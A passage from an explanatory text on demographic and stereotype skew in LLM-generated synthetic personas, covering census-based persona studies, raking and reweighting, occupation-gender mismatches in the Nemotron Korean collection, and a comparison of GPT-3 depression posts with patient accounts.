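A researcher can instead take age and gender from official statistics and let a model write the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how much the model should add. They compared four kinds of persona:

1. Age, sex, race and state from US census data, with nothing written by a model.
2. The same, plus attributes such as education and occupation that a model chose from fixed categories.
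3. The same, plus open-ended attributes such as political affiliation and leisure interests.
4. The census attributes, plus a free description by a model.

Researchers generated about a million personas with six open models, then had models vote and answer survey questions as those people. When Llama 3.1 70B both generated the personas and voted as them, the personas based only on census data came closest to the actual 2024 presidential election results. The personas with free-form descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted toward the Democrats, although those results were presumably in the training data.

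Personas with more model-written content were also more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These questions had no real answers for comparison, but a car company that relied on the simulation could badly misjudge its market.

A possible explanation is that the descriptions became more positive as the model added detail. They often included words such as "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship.

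This study measured skew in opinions, not in gender or age. It is relevant here because all four kinds of persona started from the same census data, so the mix of ages and sexes can't explain the drift. Reweighting by age and sex would not have removed it.

### Personas based on official statistics

Nemotron-Personas uses official statistics for more of the profile. In the American collection, a statistical model based on census tables jointly samples attributes such as age, sex and education. A language model then turns them into a profile and writes descriptions of the person. According to Greco and colleagues, a language model working alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution.

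Song and Hong divided the million records in the Korean collection into 204 groups by sex, age group and province, and compared each group's share with official figures. The total variation distances, mentioned earlier, were 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 population register and 0.56 from the 2024 census. A million people drawn at random from the census distribution would usually be 0.45 to 0.57 points away from it, so the second distance is within the range expected from chance.

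The personas include too few older people compared with the 2026 register, mostly because the population aged while the personas stayed the same. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas but 16.3% of the registered adults, and the largest shortage among the 204 groups is of women that age in Seoul. In the January 2025 register, the share aged 70 and over was also 15.2%, and the personas' total distance from that register is only 0.75 points. A developer who reuses an old collection should compare it with current figures.

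#### Raking step by step

The invented finance test used the population share of every combination of age and gender. Often only the separate totals are available, for instance that 51% of adults are women and 30% are 60 or over. Raking adjusts the weights to match one total at a time:

1. Multiply the weights of all women by one number and those of all men by another, so that the gender totals are right.
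2. Do the same for the two age groups. This usually makes the gender totals slightly wrong again.
3. Repeat both steps until neither total changes noticeably.

Applied to the finance test, raking gives these shares:

| Stage | Women under 60 | Men under 60 | Women 60+ | Men 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 45.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| After matching gender | 48.3% | 42.0% | 2.7% | 7.0% |
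| After matching age | 37.4% | 32.6% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| After matching gender again | 41.7% | 29.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Final result | 41.3% | 28.7% | 9.7% | 20.3% |
| Adult population | 35.0% | 35.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The age and gender totals are now correct, but older women still count for only 9.7% instead of 16%. Raking preserves the original association between age and gender, and the older users in this test were mostly men. The chatbot's score becomes 85.1%, between the original 88.5% and the 83.8% from weighting every combination of age and gender.

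Raking worked better on the Korean personas because they were much closer to the population from the start. Matching sex, age group and province cut the distance to the 2026 register from 1.81 to 0.73 points, and no persona's weight changed by more than 10%. Weighting all 204 groups separately reduced the distance to zero by construction, which was possible because every group had at least 246 personas. When age was split into single years, 25 of the 2,754 groups were empty, so weighting could not represent them.

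### Realistic totals with unrealistic combinations

Neither kind of weighting is designed to correct attributes outside the calculation, such as occupation. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, had already checked some of these in the same Korean records. NVIDIA's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, without interactions. Bae compared the results with official statistics:

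| Occupation group | Women among personas | Women in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Elementary occupations | 42.7% | 51.4% |

Women's share of the three most male-dominated occupational groups was 2.1 to 3.0 times the official figure, although their share of the whole collection was almost exactly right. The model-written worker profiles in which nearly everyone in an occupation had the same gender showed the opposite pattern. To make the comparison, Bae sorted more than 2,000 job titles into official categories. A second way of sorting them gave similar shares but moved the summary measure just past the threshold for failure, so the direction of the skew is more certain than the pass-or-fail result.

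Combinations of age and gender were also inaccurate. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. Among the personas, the figure was 1.1% for men aged 19 to 25 and slightly higher for men in their early thirties. Only 28% of the women aged 60 and over were in the labour force, compared with 41% in official statistics. Part of that gap may exist because Bae counted job seekers as outside the labour force. Still, a test of pension advice built from these personas would probably include too few older women who work, even if it had the right number of older women.

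Some combinations of traits were realistic. First names suited the personas' birth years, and the marital status percentages for women and men were within three points of official figures.

The American collection had a similar problem with occupations. About half of its construction labourers were women, compared with about 4% in official statistics. PersonaHub, another team's collection, is harder to check. Bae's search of its first million entries found only 1,591 with a clear gender and occupation, and a developer can't reweight personas whose attributes are unknown.

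Bae can't tell whether NVIDIA intended the more even gender mix or the language model or sampling software introduced it. A more even mix might be desirable in a test of career advice, where female machine operators would otherwise be rare. Bae considers the personas suitable for testing software and prompts, but not for estimating how many women work in an occupation.

### Hobbies, families and ways of writing

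Each Korean record also has seven written descriptions, one each for work, sports, arts, travel, food and family, plus a summary. A collection could have the right number of 75-year-old women and still describe them all as devoted grandmothers who enjoy gardening.

*Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) sorted the million records into four types by the personas' media use: mostly viewing, mostly reading, mostly listening, and few mentions of media. The mix of types changed steeply with age, and older personas' mentions of media skewed towards viewing. That could be a stereotype or an accurate description of older Koreans, and only a comparison with real media habits would show which. The categories also can't show how the texts portray women and men in their families or at work.

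Some persona generators make writing style depend on age. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes 743,010 personas for varying the style of test requests. Its prompt tells the model to derive each persona's writing style from age, education, digital fluency and native language. If the model portrays older people as hesitant when they write to chatbots, a developer who uses these personas will test a chatbot on that portrayal rather than on how older people write.

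Comparing words can help find such patterns. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) first removes words that only repeat the gender or race in the prompt. It then looks for words that distinguish one group's self-descriptions from those of a reference group (men, in the case of gender). A developer could use this method to compare family descriptions of women and men of the same age and occupation. Not every distinctive word is a stereotype, so people would still have to read the results.

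In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants judged ten personas written by people and ten written by AI. They found the AI personas clearer and more informative, but also significantly more positive and more stereotypical. The human writers were experts in human-computer interaction who had little experience creating personas, and twenty personas are too few to show how general the difference is.

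### Depression in generated and human text

In an older study, *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity*, Mori, Ignat and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write 3,120 posts about the main source of stress in a depressed person's life. The prompts specified one of two genders and one of four racial groups, but no age. The researchers compared the resulting dataset, HEADROOM, topic by topic with an earlier analysis of 2,607 survey answers from psychiatric patients.

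Eight of the eleven broad topics in GPT-3's posts also appeared in the patients' answers, including work, health, family and money. Health and relationships were more prominent among women in both sets. But GPT-3's posts never mentioned suicide or self-harm, which often come up in real accounts of depression. The researchers suggest that restrictions on the model may be the reason. A mental health chatbot could therefore do well on these posts without being tested on the most urgent kind of message.

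The two sets also differed on financial stress, which was more prominent for women among the patients but for men in GPT-3's posts. Words about home were more common among male patients, but in GPT-3's output they were more common in the posts it wrote as women. Both gaps in GPT-3's word use were small, but they follow the traditional idea that men worry about money and women about the home.

Comparing only the vocabulary of each topic would not have revealed the reversal. The researchers scored how similar the main words for each topic were in the two sets, and money had the highest score (0.94, compared with 0.75 for random words). GPT-3 wrote about financial stress in much the same words as the patients did, but attributed it to the wrong gender. A financial support service that used these posts as test cases would see too few women with money problems.
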